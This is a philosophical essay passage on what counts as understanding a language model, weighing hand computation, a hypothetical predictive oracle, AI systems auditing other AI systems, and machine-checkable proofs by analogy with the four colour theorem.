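Imagine a person who works out a language model's answer by hand. For a model with 8 billion weights, one token takes about 16 billion multiplications and additions. At one per second, without sleep, she would need around 500 years to reach the word "Austin". She would have made no mistakes and omitted nothing, and she still couldn't say that the model had gone by way of Texas. (Philosophers such as Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz continue the separate debate, familiar from Searle's Chinese room, over whether the model itself understands.)

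Her case is awkward for anyone who defines understanding as the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. Given another 500 years, she can answer any such question about a single input. But she can't answer without repeating the whole calculation, or say anything about all inputs at once. Under most of the positions, she doesn't understand the model, for one of these reasons. If Wolfram is right about large networks, though, in some cases nobody may be able to do much better.

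A hypothetical oracle might always predict correctly what a model will do without ever giving a reason. A second copy of the model with the same settings already does this for one input at a time, but nobody thinks that copying a model is a way to understand it. A more powerful oracle could answer general questions, such as whether any text of under a thousand tokens would make the model help to build a weapon. Its owner could have every "never" claim that Olah hopes for and still know nothing about features or circuits.

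This shows that Olah's argument supports learning the mechanism as a means to such claims. People need it because they have no other way to reach them, and the oracle would give them one. Krishnan could say that they had then achieved their goal and could stop. Someone who insists that the owner still doesn't understand the model must value knowing why for its own sake, as Marr did when he asked both what a system computes and why. In practice, the owner would also have to find out that the oracle is always right. She could test it on samples, which would leave her with Olah's original problem, or she could find out how the oracle works.

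In the last case, an AI system explains another AI system completely and correctly, but the explanation is too long and strange for any person to follow. Olah compares this to the four colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, more than anyone could check by hand. Olah admits to some distaste for interpretability done this way, but he is more concerned about trust, because people who rely on one AI to audit another have to ask whether the auditor is safe.

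In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof-checking program to verify the four-color theorem, and people can understand the core of that program even if they can't follow the proof. If an AI's explanation came with a proof that a simple program could check, people could trust the conclusion for the same reason. The proofs of accuracy for tiny networks are of this kind, but shortening them made them much weaker. Without a checkable proof, people could only test whether the explanation led to correct predictions and successful interventions. That would satisfy Nanda's team, who ask no more of explanations that people can read.

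Whether anybody would then understand the model depends on how far understanding can be shared. No single engineer understands a whole airliner, but each part has someone who understands it and can explain it well enough for a colleague to spot a mistake. With the unreadable explanation, one part is left to a system that can't explain it to anyone. Olah suggests a middle course in which AI systems speed up the research and people verify the parts that matter. This works only if those parts are short enough for a person to check.
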